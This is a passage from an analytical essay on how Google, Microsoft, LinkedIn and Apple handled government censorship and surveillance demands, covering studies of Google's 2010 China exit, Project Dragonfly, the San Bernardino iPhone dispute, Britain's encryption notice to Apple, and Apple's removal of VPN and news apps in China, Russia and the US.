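Several groups of economists have used the loss of Google as a natural experiment, an event that affects some people but not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome being studied. Most of them compare how the outcome changed in an affected group and in a similar, less affected group over the same period, and use the difference between the two changes to estimate the effect. For example, if patents fell by 10 per cent among affected inventors and by 4 per cent among the others, the estimated effect would be a fall of 6 percentage points.

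*Shadow of the great firewall* (Zheng and Wang, 2020) examines how the state's complete block of Google in June 2014 affected inventors in China. It compares patents they filed in the United States with similar patents by inventors in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore. After the block, inventors in China drew less on ideas far from their own fields, and the economic value of their inventions fell by about 8 per cent, or $57,000, relative to the comparison group. These findings are not direct evidence about Google's decision in 2010.

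Other researchers start from 2010. In *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation*, Kong, Lin and colleagues found a large and lasting fall in the amount and quality of innovation at firms that relied on foreign knowledge. These were firms that had cited foreign patents before Google's exit, according to the paper's online appendix.

*Information accessibility and knowledge creation* (Hussinger and Palladini, 2024) compares 1,141 academic economists in mainland China with 1,004 in Hong Kong and Taiwan between 2007 and 2017. After adjusting for the number of co-authors, it estimates that the mainland researchers published 28 per cent less than they would have if Google had stayed, and received 30 per cent fewer citations. Researchers with foreign co-authors lost less, perhaps because those colleagues could tell them about new work abroad. The quarter of researchers with the highest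 impact before the exit lost the most, and their publications fell by 39.5 per cent.

These effects are very large and appeared surprisingly fast. Output fell in 2011, although papers often take a year or more to publish and mainland users could still click through to the Hong Kong site in the second half of 2010. Hussinger and Palladini suggest that some authors needed Google to finish papers already under review. That could explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it. Their sample is also narrow, because it leaves out anyone who moved between countries or did not publish both before and after 2010.

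*Internet searching and stock price crash risk* (Xu, Xuan and Zheng, 2021) compared Chinese companies that people had often looked up on Google with those they had looked up less. After Google's withdrawal, the risk of a sudden share price collapse rose by 19 per cent for the first group. Share prices also reacted 36 per cent more strongly to negative posts online. Zheng explains in RMIT's *Restricting internet searches causes stock market instability* that restricted search gives managers more chance to hide bad news. Investors may then learn about several problems at once and sell in a panic.

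The crash result may depend on which companies the researchers include. *Retail Investors' Accessibility to the Internet and Firm-Specific Information Flows* (Ren, 2021) repeated the study with similar results, but found no statistically significant effect on crash risk in its own matched sample. It did find that the affected companies' share prices moved more closely with the market and their industry, which suggests that investors knew less about each company.

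Wang and colleagues studied Chinese companies' announcements to investors between 2007 and 2014. After Google's exit, announcements about foreign deals became more optimistic compared with those about domestic deals. Google had been especially useful for finding foreign information, so this fits the idea that managers exaggerate more when investors cannot easily check the facts.

The researchers disagree about when users lost access. Wang and colleagues date a complete ban on Google search to 30 March 2010, while Hussinger and Palladini date the loss of some main services to 30 June. Google could hardly have held almost a fifth of the search market at the end of 2010 if nobody on the mainland could use it, so access more likely worsened in stages. If so, the 2010 results are harder to interpret, because the studies measure the combined effects of Google's decision, the state's interference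 and users' gradual move to Baidu.

The studies also provide little evidence about censorship itself. Google.cn was already censored before the exit, so they compare access to a censored Google with worse access to Google, not a censored search engine with an uncensored one. They measure patents, academic papers and share prices, which cannot show whether people in China saw more or less political information after 2010, or whether Google could have softened the rules by staying.

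If anything, the results support Google's original argument for entering China. Even with political results removed, Google seems to have helped people find things they could not easily find through Baidu. Someone can accept this and still think Google should not have censored its results.

### Dragonfly and the return to the idea

In August 2018 the news site The Intercept revealed that Google was developing a censored search app for China, code-named Dragonfly. Two weeks later Sundar Pichai, chief executive since 2015, acknowledged the project at a staff meeting. He called it "exploratory", according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Google in China*. Brin, who had pushed for the withdrawal in 2010, said at the same meeting that Google started a new project for China every year or so.

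Many employees were not reassured. They argued about Dragonfly on internal message boards, and someone leaked Pichai's and Brin's remarks while the meeting was still going on. About 1,400 employees signed a letter saying they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their work. Brandon Downey, a former engineer who had worked on an earlier Google service for China, publicly accused the company of "kowtowing to dictators".

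Pichai's defence in October 2018 closely resembled Google's in 2006. He said the company would be able to answer well over 99 per cent of searches. But users had less protection than in 2006, because the full Google.com was no longer available in China as an alternative.

In July 2019 a Google executive told a US Senate committee that the company had terminated Dragonfly. The protest probably contributed by keeping the project in the news and making it harder to staff. But members of Congress had also attacked the project, and Google would still have needed the Chinese government's permission to launch it. Outsiders cannot tell which of these problems was decisive.

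Dragonfly shows how easily a company can reconsider resistance that rests on its own policy. Google never launched another censored search engine in China after 2010. But its decision that year did not stop later managers from building one, and employees had to fight the issue again eight years later. Even the founder most responsible for the 2010 decision was willing to defend the experiment.

### Microsoft's decision to stay

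Microsoft faced the same demands as Google but kept its censored search engine. It launched a test version of the search engine in China in January 2006, under its MSN brand. Human Rights Watch found that MSN's search engine censored more than google.cn but gave users more varied political and religious information than Yahoo or Baidu. The search engine told users about missing results on some searches but not on others.

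Like Google, Microsoft protected its email users by keeping their data abroad. It refused Chinese requests for information about Hotmail users on the grounds that the data was outside Chinese jurisdiction, but it complied with demands to hide content.

Microsoft continued to offer a censored version of Bing in China after Google stopped censoring its search results there. Chinese users therefore kept a foreign search engine, but Microsoft had to keep removing results. The filtering appeared to spread beyond China at least once. On the Tiananmen anniversary in 2021, Bing showed users in the United States and elsewhere no images for "tank man", the unknown protester who stood in front of a column of tanks in 1989. Microsoft blamed accidental human error. Geo-blocking protects users in other countries from censorship only if a company keeps its national versions separate.

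LinkedIn, a professional network that Microsoft bought in 2016, opened a Chinese version in 2014 and agreed to censor it. In 2021 it hid the profiles of several foreign journalists and researchers from users in China because of the profiles' content. This was more personal than removing a link from a search page, because these people disappeared from a network that others used to check their careers and contact them.

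In October 2021 LinkedIn announced that it would close its Chinese network, citing a more difficult operating environment and greater compliance requirements. Unlike Google in 2010, it did not say it was refusing to censor. It replaced the network with InCareer, a jobs app that did not let users share posts or articles, which left officials much less to censor. InCareer closed in August 2023. By then, American AI companies were releasing chatbots that they did not offer in China.

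## Apple's refusal to weaken the iPhone for the FBI, and the later British order

The demands on Yahoo and Google concerned existing records and search results, but in 2016 the FBI asked Apple to create a new version of the iPhone's software with weaker security. Apple publicly refused, and the dispute is probably the best-known American case of compelled assistance.

The iPhone belonged to the health department of San Bernardino County, California. Its user, Syed Rizwan Farook, was one of two attackers who killed 14 people in the county on 2 December 2015. The FBI seized the phone the next day under a warrant but did not know the passcode. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong guesses, and it imposed longer and longer waits between them.

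On 16 February 2016 prosecutors asked a federal magistrate judge, Sheri Pym, to make Apple help. She signed an order the same day, without hearing from Apple first.

### What the order required

The US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) required "reasonable technical assistance" that would achieve three things:

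- The phone would not erase its data, however many guesses failed.
- The FBI could submit passcodes electronically, through the phone's port or a wireless connection, instead of tapping them in by hand.
- The software would add no delay between guesses beyond what the hardware itself caused.

The order suggested that Apple write software that would run in the phone's temporary memory without changing the stored data. Apple would code the software with the phone's unique identifier so that it worked only on that phone. Apple could keep the phone on its premises and let the FBI enter passcode guesses remotely, or it could propose another method if the government agreed. Apple had five business days to object that complying would be an unreasonable burden.

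The software would have made it practical for the FBI to guess the passcode, so Apple would not have had to decrypt anything itself. An iPhone of that period needed about 80 milliseconds to check a passcode, so a computer could have tried all 10,000 four-digit codes in less than 14 minutes and all one million six-digit codes in about 22 hours. Only Apple could supply the software, because iPhones reject system software that lacks Apple's digital signature.

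Apple had already given the FBI the data it could reach, including the phone's backups on iCloud, Apple's online storage service. The latest backup was from 19 October, about six weeks before the attack. Apple's engineers' suggestions for getting newer data included letting the phone make a new backup over a Wi-Fi network it had used before. That could not work because county staff had reset the iCloud password at the FBI's request soon after the attack.

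Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, warned of a "dangerous precedent" in a public letter to customers. The government stressed that the software would work on only one phone. Apple's concern that other prosecutors would then ask for the same thing was realistic, since by the end of February the company and the government were arguing over locked devices in about a dozen cases.

### The dispute over the All Writs Act

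The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to their work and "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". The act fills gaps in other laws, since Congress cannot foresee every order a court might need.

In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court held that a court could use the All Writs Act to make a telephone company help the FBI install a pen register, a device that records the numbers a phone dials. Courts now consider how closely the company is connected to the matter, how heavy the burden on it would be, and whether the government needs its help. According to the National Law Review's summary of their application, prosecutors in the San Bernardino case argued that only Apple could help, that the burden was reasonable, and that the FBI could not get past the phone's security without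 the company. They also accused Apple of protecting its brand.

Apple replied on 25 February that the act gave courts no power to "conscript" a company into writing software to break into its own products. It also argued that the decision belonged to Congress, which had debated such powers for years without granting them.

Four days later a magistrate judge in New York accepted that last argument in another case. Orenstein (2016), in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc*, refused to make Apple unlock the iPhone of Jun Feng, who had pleaded guilty to a methamphetamine conspiracy. The government asked for less than it had in California, because Feng's phone ran older software that Apple could bypass without building anything new.

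Orenstein began with a 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act. It requires telephone carriers to keep their networks open to lawful wiretaps but exempts "information services", a category he thought easily included Apple. Officials and legislators had since discussed extending such duties to companies like Apple, but Congress had not done so. He concluded that a court could not use a gap-filling law to give investigators a power that Congress had considered and declined to grant.

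The government replied that the 1994 law dealt with data in transit, not data stored on a phone, and that Congress's failure to act proved little because a bill can fail for many reasons. Orenstein answered the second point by imagining that the president proposed a law authorising these orders and every member of Congress voted against it. On the government's reading of the All Writs Act, courts could still issue the orders, because Congress would only have rejected the power, not prohibited it.

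The example shows a real problem with the government's theory, but Congress had never held such a vote. In 2015 its members had also introduced three bills that would have stopped the government from forcing companies to give this kind of help, and Congress had not passed those either. Congress seems to have been more undecided than opposed, which favours the government. Orenstein himself called it "a close call" whether existing laws implied a ban on such orders.

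Orenstein also found that all the *New York Telephone* factors favoured Apple. The telephone company had owned the lines the suspects used, it was a regulated utility, and the agents mainly needed it to give them access. Feng, by contrast, owned his phone, and Apple had nothing to do with his crime. The government pointed out that Apple still owned the phone's software and only licensed it to Feng. Orenstein answered that this theory would let the government enlist the maker of almost any internet-connected device.

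The ruling did not bind Pym or any other judge. The government repeated its request, but the case ended in April 2016, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc*, after someone gave investigators the passcode.

Orenstein's account also shows that Apple's resistance was new. Apple had helped the government get past passcodes at least 70 times before. When drug agents asked about Feng's phone, Apple said it would unlock it if a court ordered it to, and supplied technical wording for the order. Orenstein was sceptical, and questioned whether the order would be legal before Apple did. Apple had not yet been able to respond when he declined to sign it, and its first brief discussed only feasibility and burden, so he had to ask for its view on the legal question. Apple's managers chose to fight, and from then on the company objected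 to every such order it received.

### Code as speech

Apple also argued that the order violated the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people say things as well as its power to silence them. If writing software is speech, an order to write it is compelled speech. Apple said the order would force it to write and sign code that contradicted its views on security.

The idea that code is speech came from earlier disputes over encryption. In the 1990s, the researcher Daniel Bernstein challenged export controls that restricted him from publishing encryption software. The district court ruled that code is speech and that the controls burdened his rights, according to *Apple v. FBI*, a case page by EPIC, a privacy group that supported Apple. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but then withdrew its opinion, which left Apple with a weaker precedent.

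Bernstein wanted to publish his code for other people to read. Apple's code would have run on one phone in a laboratory, and the government argued that this conveyed no message to anyone. Apple could answer that by signing the software, it vouches for it to every iPhone. The government's position seems stronger. Companies write code for practical purposes when they comply with safety rules or tax laws, and few people would call that compelled speech.

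No court decided the question in the San Bernardino case. An AI company might have a better claim than Apple did if the American government ordered it to change what its chatbot says about politics, because the public would read the altered software's output.

### How the case ended

Pym was due to hear both sides on 22 March 2016. Yahoo, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook had filed in support of Apple, along with many security experts. Police associations and families of some victims supported the government.

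The hearing never took place. On 20 March an outside company showed FBI leaders a way into the phone, and the next day prosecutors asked for a postponement. A week later they reported that the FBI had the data. On 29 March, Pym's *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016) cancelled her earlier order and dismissed both sides' motions as moot.

Apple never wrote the software, but no court said that it had been entitled to refuse, and the government could make the same argument again. The FBI declined to tell Apple how the break-in worked, so Apple could not easily fix the flaw for other customers. The FBI found only information about Farook's work on the phone and nothing about the plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter’s iPhone was delayed* (2018).

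The case's sudden end raised suspicion that the FBI had never needed Apple's help. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, reported her concerns internally. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) found that James Comey, the FBI's director, was right when he told Congress that the FBI could not get into the phone, and that nobody had hidden a way in. But it found that the FBI had searched poorly for one before going to court.

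The FBI's cryptographic unit led the search for a way into the iPhone. It asked other units and agencies what they already had but did not ask their outside suppliers. The chief of another unit, which handled hacking for national security work, knew a supplier that was almost 90 per cent of the way to a solution. He said nobody had asked him, and that he believed there was a "line in the sand" against using classified tools in criminal cases. He began contacting suppliers only after a managers' meeting on 11 February, five days before prosecutors went to court. The FBI later disputed that he had sped up the work, saying the supplier had finished it independently.

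The head of the cryptographic unit told the inspector general he had been frustrated that the solution meant the case against Apple could not continue, and that he had criticized his colleague for bringing in the supplier. Hess described the phone as the "poster child" for the FBI's wider problem with encryption.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had also filed a brief for Apple, said the inspector general's report supported its long-held suspicion that the FBI cared more about a precedent than about this phone (EFF, 2018). That seems true of one unit chief. It is less convincing for the FBI as a whole, because another part of the bureau found the supplier and the FBI's leaders then gave up the case. The government had not checked properly before telling Pym that it needed Apple's help, and the inspector general's findings do weaken that claim.

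### Encryption that the company cannot undo

Apple's managers could have reversed their refusal at any time, but they could not have unlocked data that only a user's devices can decrypt. American law allows for such designs. Under the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, a carrier need not decrypt a customer's communications unless it provided the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt them.

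In the San Bernardino case, Apple could truthfully say that it was unable to read Farook's phone, because it did not know the passcode. But it could have helped the FBI guess the passcode, because it controlled the software that limited the guesses. Newer iPhones enforce the delays between guesses in a separate security chip, which makes such help harder to give. A long passcode protects the user even without the delays. At 80 milliseconds a guess, trying every combination of six lowercase letters and digits would take about five and a half years.

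Data stored outside the phone was another weak point. Apple could give the FBI Farook's old iCloud backups because it held the keys to them, and it still holds the keys to customers' backups under iCloud's standard settings. In 2022 Apple introduced Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys for backups, photos, notes and most other iCloud data only on the user's devices. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) points out that Apple can still read iCloud mail, contacts and calendars.

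Secure design also cannot stop an outside company from finding a flaw, as the FBI's supplier did, and it protects users only while the manufacturer may lawfully offer it. The 1994 act does not let American law enforcement agencies prohibit a manufacturer from adopting a security feature, but a British law may give the government there a similar power.

### Britain's secret notice

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the British home secretary give a company a "technical capability notice", an order to maintain the ability to help with surveillance. The company may not disclose the notice. On 7 February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Apple had received one in January.

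Court documents described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* suggest that the notice covered iCloud users anywhere in the world and required Apple to remove encryption where "reasonably practicable", including for data under Advanced Data Protection. The police or intelligence agencies would still have needed a warrant to see a particular person's data.

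Later in February, Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain. It said existing users would have to turn the setting off themselves to keep their iCloud accounts, but by November 2026 it had reportedly not set a deadline. The setting remained available in other countries.

People disagree about whether this counts as refusal. Computer Weekly writes that Apple withdrew the feature rather than comply, while Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, thinks Apple "effectively complied" by withdrawing it. Both descriptions are partly right. The withdrawal is consistent with Apple's statement that it has never built a backdoor or master key and never will. But new British users now have only the standard protection, so Apple can decrypt their backups when it receives a warrant. For those users, the government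 got most of what it wanted without Apple writing any new software. It did not get access to protected accounts abroad, which the first notice had apparently also demanded.

The US government put more pressure on Britain than Apple could have alone. Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, wrote on 25 February 2025 of her "grave concern" about Americans' data. Two days later President Trump compared the demand to "something, you know, that you hear about with China". In July a British official told the *Financial Times* that the Home Office would basically have to back down. On 19 August Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a backdoor to American citizens' data.

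Her wording mattered, because on 1 October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a second notice in September, this time aimed at British users. Two senior British figures told the newspaper that Washington was no longer pressing them to withdraw it. American pressure seems to have narrowed the demand to exclude Americans, but British users still could not turn on Advanced Data Protection.

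### The tribunal case

Apple had also brought a claim before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears surveillance cases. The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the hearing secret. Singh and Johnson (2025) refused in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, saying that an entirely secret hearing would be "a truly extraordinary step". Two campaign groups, Privacy International and Liberty, brought a separate claim with two individuals.

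The tribunal dismissed Apple's claim in October 2025, with both sides' agreement, because of a "change in circumstances". Bernard Keenan, a law lecturer at University College London, suggested to Computer Weekly that Apple might have doubted it could win against a notice limited to British users. But Apple brought a new claim in July 2026.

The Home Office still would not say whether a notice existed. Its evidence was that ministers and officials had never confirmed or denied one, and that an investigation had found no government source for the newspaper reports. The tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), rejected the Home Office's case for secrecy on 19 November and confirmed that the home secretary had given Apple a notice. They inferred that the government had authorised the briefings behind the press reports, so official confirmation would tell criminals and hostile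 states little they did not already know. The judges said that "anyone with even a passing interest" knew about the notice (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*).

The Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) explains that the ruling was narrow. The content of the notice remains secret, and the tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. Both sides expect to agree on a timetable for a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

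The secrecy has also limited what Apple can tell its own government. Two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the vice president and the attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress. In 2016 Cook published an open letter the day after the order, asking the public to take his side. Apple could not make such an appeal in Britain, where the public learned of the notice from a leak.

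Apple's best argument from 2016 is also weaker in Britain. Orenstein could say that Congress had never granted the power, but Parliament has passed a law that authorises these notices. Apple therefore questions whether the law lets the government regulate the security features a company offers, and whether the notice interferes with rights under the European Convention on Human Rights more than its purpose requires.

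After the November ruling, a government spokesperson said that Apple had helped the police for several years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". That ability depends on Apple holding the encryption keys. If the tribunal accepts the government's position, Apple may be unable to offer British users a service that it cannot decrypt. The spokesperson added that such decisions should be made by elected governments and independent judges, not "in the boardrooms of technology companies".

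This is a serious argument in a country with independent judges, particularly when the police need a warrant for each person's data. But a notice that weakens security for everyone in Britain affects many people who are not suspected of anything and who cannot judge whether it is proportionate while its terms are secret. Apple has at least been able to contest the notice in court. It has made no comparable public challenge in China or Russia, where it has removed apps on government orders.

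## Apple's removal of VPN and other apps on government orders

Apple has usually removed an app when a government objected to it. It removed 2,045 apps on government demands in 2025, more than half of them in Russia. Its disputes with the FBI and the British government were over data on people's phones and in their accounts, rather than apps.

### Why the App Store is useful to a censor

In most countries, iPhone owners can install apps only from Apple's App Store. The main exception is the European Union, where the law makes Apple allow rival stores. Apple runs a separate version of the store for each of 175 countries and regions, so it can remove an app in Russia and keep offering it everywhere else. Apple says in its *2025 App Store Transparency Report* that it removes an app only where the authority demanding the removal has jurisdiction, which is a form of geo-blocking.

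To block a VPN on the network, a state has to find the servers that carry its traffic, and the operator can keep opening new ones. Red Shield VPN, which Apple removed from its Russian App Store in July 2024, said the authorities had blocked thousands of its servers over six years without cutting off its users. It complained that Apple had done the job "much more effectively for them", according to The Record's *Apple reportedly removes 25 VPN services from Russian App Store*. Red Shield was angry and had lost business, but its point is sound, because a regulator that gets Apple to remove an app does not need to find any servers.

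After Apple removes an app, people who already have it can keep using it, but they get no more updates from the store. This hurts VPNs more than most apps, because their developers must keep changing how they disguise traffic as censors learn to recognise it. Users can get round a removal by switching their Apple account to another country, as Red Shield advised. Removals from Google Play are easier to get round, because Android phones accept apps from outside Google's store.

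The restriction depends on the country of a person's account, not their location. GreatFire, a group that monitors Chinese censorship, pointed out in *About those 674 apps that Apple censored in China* that someone with a Chinese account cannot install a VPN app even on a trip to the United States.

### The 2017 removals in China

In 2017 new Chinese regulations required VPN apps to have government authorisation, as MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple Why VPN Apps Were Removed* (2017) explains. That July Apple removed most of the major VPN apps from its Chinese store at the request of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Tim Cook said he would rather not have removed them but had to comply, 9to5Mac reported.

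US senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Patrick Leahy, a Democrat, wrote to Cook in October that they worried Apple might be helping China censor and monitor the internet. They reminded him that he had accepted a free expression award that year. Apple replied that it had removed 674 VPN apps from the Chinese store in 2017. GreatFire called this the first time Apple had been open about its censorship in China, and credited the senators with forcing the admission.

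Cook defended Apple's approach at a conference in China that December. He said companies should show up and participate because "nothing ever changes from the sideline". Google had defended google.cn in 2006 by arguing that it would immediately give users more information. Cook made the more ambitious claim that companies can help change things by staying.

There is little sign of that in the App Store. GreatFire objected that Apple had said much the same since it entered China in 2008, while censorship had got worse. In 2019 the group found 29 popular Tibetan-themed apps missing from the Chinese store, including games and apps for religious study and tourism. Apple could fairly answer that no company can change Chinese policy by itself, but that would greatly weaken Cook's argument for taking part.

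GreatFire also warned that tools for getting round censorship would stop working if all the web hosts, domain registrars and other services they depend on outside China followed Apple's example and obeyed Chinese orders. This is a good argument against treating local law as a sufficient reason to comply. But many of those firms have little to lose in China, whereas Greater China was Apple's largest market outside the United States, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in MacDailyNews' *U.S. Senators Ted Cruz and Patrick Leahy blast Apple CEO Tim Cook* (2017). Apple also had most of its iPhones assembled in China. The government could therefore threaten both its sales and its production, while Google had risked only a small part of its revenue in 2010.

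A company that felt unable to refuse could still have tried to limit the damage. In August 2017 David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, asked Apple whether it had tried to reduce the number or types of apps it took down, and whether it had told Chinese customers which apps were missing and why. After reading Apple's reply to the senators, GreatFire wanted to know whether the authorities' order had listed all 674 apps. If it had not, Apple had over-complied by removing apps the order didn't name.

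### Messaging apps and iCloud data

Apple also removed apps that people used for news and conversation. It removed the *New York Times* app from its Chinese store in late 2016 and Skype in October 2017. In 2024 it removed Meta's WhatsApp and Threads. Apple said it had to follow the law where it operates "even when we disagree", according to TechRadar's *Apple removes custom VPN clients from Russian App Store amid Telegram crackdown*. China was already blocking both Meta services on its networks, so people there needed a VPN to use them, and Apple had made VPN apps hard to get too.

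Apple's decision about iCloud may have been more dangerous for individual users than its app removals. In February 2018, to comply with a new cybersecurity law, Apple handed the operation of mainland Chinese customers' iCloud accounts to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a company owned by the government of Guizhou province. It also began storing the encryption keys for those accounts in China. When the keys were kept in the United States, Chinese police who wanted to read someone's files had to go through the American legal system, but after the move they could use Chinese law.

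Apple said that it, not its partner, controlled the keys, and that it had built no backdoor. That should stop the partner from reading customers' files on its own initiative, but it does not protect a customer if Apple obeys a police order that is valid under Chinese law. Google and Microsoft had kept their Chinese users' email abroad to avoid this situation, which had badly harmed Shi Tao.

### Russia's rising count

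Apple stopped selling its products in Russia in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, but it kept the App Store open there. It removed 7 apps at the Russian authorities' request that year, 12 in 2023, 171 in 2024 and 1,213 in 2025, according to Meduza's *Apple removed 1,213 apps at Russia’s internet regulator’s request in 2025*. Russia accounted for 59 per cent of such removals worldwide in 2025.

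Apple's reports give the legal grounds for removals but do not name the apps. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Apple reveals it bowed to Kremlin pressure to remove 190 apps* (2026) found that Roskomnadzor, Russia's internet regulator, relied on the law for blocking websites in 182 of the 190 removals between 2022 and 2024. That law covers incitement to terrorism, but also material from "undesirable organisations", a label the Russian state has given to many independent media and campaign groups. Seven others concerned illegal securities trading, online fraud and the theft of personal data.

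Some of the orders may have been justified, but the apps Apple removed in 2024 included those of Radio Liberty and Current Time, two news outlets funded by the United States, and one that opposition leader Alexei Navalny's foundation made for that year's presidential election.

The Russian investigative outlet iStories thinks most of the 2025 removals were VPN services. Google's figures support this, since Roskomnadzor sent the company 801 demands that year to remove services for getting round internet blocks. The two companies' figures don't show which was more obedient, because Google's counts demands received and Apple's counts apps removed.

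Apple's reasons for obeying Russia are less obvious than its reasons for obeying China, since it no longer sells phones in Russia. In late 2024 the company said refusing Russia's orders could mean it "would no longer be able to operate an App Store" in the country. It added that the US government had encouraged it to keep its services available there to support democratic principles.

This defence has some merit, because closing the store would leave millions of people unable to add apps to their phones easily. But the store becomes less useful to them each time Apple removes a VPN or news app. Revenue probably explains little of Apple's compliance, since Apple kept removing VPN apps even after Russia made it harder for customers to pay. In March 2026 Russia's digital ministry told the four largest mobile operators to block phone payments to Apple from 1 April, so that people could not use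 them to buy VPN services, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russians offered ‘last chance’ to buy Telegram Premium subscriptions* (2026).

Apple has also angered the Russian government without losing its App Store there. In June 2026 it removed the Russian messaging app MAX and then all of the apps from VK, Russia's largest social media company. According to Xinhua's *Apple removes apps of Russian social media giant VK from App Store* (2026), Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called the second decision "strange, to say the least" and said Moscow would ask for an explanation before deciding whether to keep dealing with Apple. VK complained that it had never been under sanctions, which suggests that Apple feared breaking sanctions law.

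Four months later the Russian store was still open, and Apple was still removing VPN apps from it. This is some evidence that Apple could refuse more of Roskomnadzor's orders than it does. The evidence is not conclusive, since the authorities may tolerate Apple partly because it obeys their orders to remove VPNs.

### Why China's count fell

Apple's figures for Russia and China moved in opposite directions between 2024 and 2025. The table's 2025 figures come from Apple's report, and its 2024 figures come from MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data* (2025).

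| Country | Apps removed on government demand, 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 171 | 1,213 |
| China (mainland) | 1,307 | 196 |
| South Korea | 79 | 108 |
| Ukraine | 55 | 0 |
| Jordan | 50 | 7 |

Vietnam came second in 2025 with 335 removals. India had 54.

Apple removed 1,307 apps in China in 2024 and 196 in 2025, but the drop probably doesn't mean that China relaxed its censorship. According to heise online's *Apple's App Store transparency report*, 1,131 of the apps removed in 2024 were games without the licence that China requires, which leaves 176 removed for all other reasons. The 2025 total is therefore compatible with as much political censorship as the year before.

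The annual figures also leave out the lasting effects of earlier removals. The 674 VPN apps removed in China in 2017 appear only in that year's figure, but people there have been without them ever since. The figures also omit apps that developers may never submit because they expect Apple to reject them in China. A government that has already had most of what it dislikes removed can have a low figure because little is left to remove. Russia's figure is high partly because its campaign is more recent.

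The totals also do not give a compliance rate, because they cover only the apps that Apple removed. An earlier report gave figures for both requests and removals. In the second half of 2018, China asked Apple to remove 626 apps and Apple removed 526, or 84 per cent, according to MacRumors (2019). Apple evidently did not carry out every request, but it did not say which apps it had kept.

### The VPN apps that nobody announced

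In early July 2024 Roskomnadzor told the news agency Interfax that Apple had removed 25 VPN apps from its Russian store. GreatFire's AppleCensorship project, which tests whether apps are available in each of Apple's national stores, checked this by identifying VPN apps from their names and descriptions and testing them repeatedly over the summer. By mid-September, 98 of the 348 apps on its list were unavailable in Russia, according to *Unveiling the Extent of VPN App Removals by Apple* (2024).

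Comparing the 98 missing apps with the official figure of 25 exaggerates the gap. Thirty-two of the apps had been missing since before July, and some of those may never have been available in Russia, or their developers may have withdrawn them after the invasion. The researchers could not date the disappearance of another eight. The remaining 58 disappeared between early July and 18 September, which is more than twice the official number.

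The developers probably did not withdraw these apps themselves, because many disappeared in batches. Eight seem to have disappeared on 8 July alone. GreatFire suggested that either Roskomnadzor had understated its demands or Apple was removing more than the regulator had asked for.

The study's findings seem more likely to reflect secret orders than over-compliance by Apple. At least 45 of the 58 apps disappeared after 7 July, when Roskomnadzor had already given its figure of 25, so it may have sent more orders without announcing them. The following year, Apple reported 171 removals at Russia's request, which could include all 58. Outsiders cannot confirm this while Apple withholds the names of the apps.

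### Tools for private servers

By 2026 Roskomnadzor was also targeting apps that let people connect to a server they have rented or set up themselves, or to one that somebody else runs, but that do not provide a VPN service. These apps are harder to block on the network because a private server may have only a few users and does not appear on any company's list.

In March Apple hid more than two dozen VPN clients and similar apps from Russian users, including Streisand, V2Box and v2RayTun, according to www1.ru's *Apple removes dozens of blocking bypass apps from Russian App Store* (2026). The authorities were blocking the messaging service Telegram at the time, so many people were looking for ways around the block. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, responded with "not cool, Apple".

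On 28 April Apple told the software company AdGuard that it was removing TrustTunnel, another app of this kind, because it included content illegal in Russia. AdGuard replied that the app contained no prohibited content and was "effectively useless" without a server, according to Tom's Guide's *AdGuard's TrustTunnel iOS client pulled from Russian App Store*. AdGuard also said that companies use the same software to protect their internal networks.

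AdGuard's description makes the app sound a little too innocent, since many people in Russia surely wanted it to get around censorship. Still, the order is hard to defend under the human rights test. Roskomnadzor used a law about prohibited information to remove a tool that contains none, and it kept every new user from getting the tool, whatever they wanted it for.

TrustTunnel and the apps that Apple had removed in March stayed on Google Play, at least at first. Google may have refused or delayed, or Roskomnadzor may not yet have asked it to remove them.

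Apple has sometimes let an app return. Happ, a popular VPN client, disappeared from the Russian App Store in June and came back a few days later. But on 27 October Apple removed Incy, one of the apps people had turned to as an alternative, according to The Moscow Times' *Apple возобновила зачистку VPN по требованиям Роскомнадзора* (2026). Incy's developers said they were looking for a way to restore it.

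### ICEBlock and the American government

In October 2025 Apple removed the app ICEBlock at the request of the US government, without a court order. The app let people anonymously report sightings of officers from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. Officials had complained about the app for months, and its developer says four of them warned him he was under investigation. Then, in September, a gunman carried out a deadly attack on an ICE office in Dallas.

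On 2 October Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that Apple had removed ICEBlock after the Justice Department contacted the company "demanding" that it do so. Apple said it had acted on information from law enforcement about the app's "safety risks" (Tsai 2025, *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store*). Google removed a similar app the same day but said the Justice Department had not approached it (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *Reported*).

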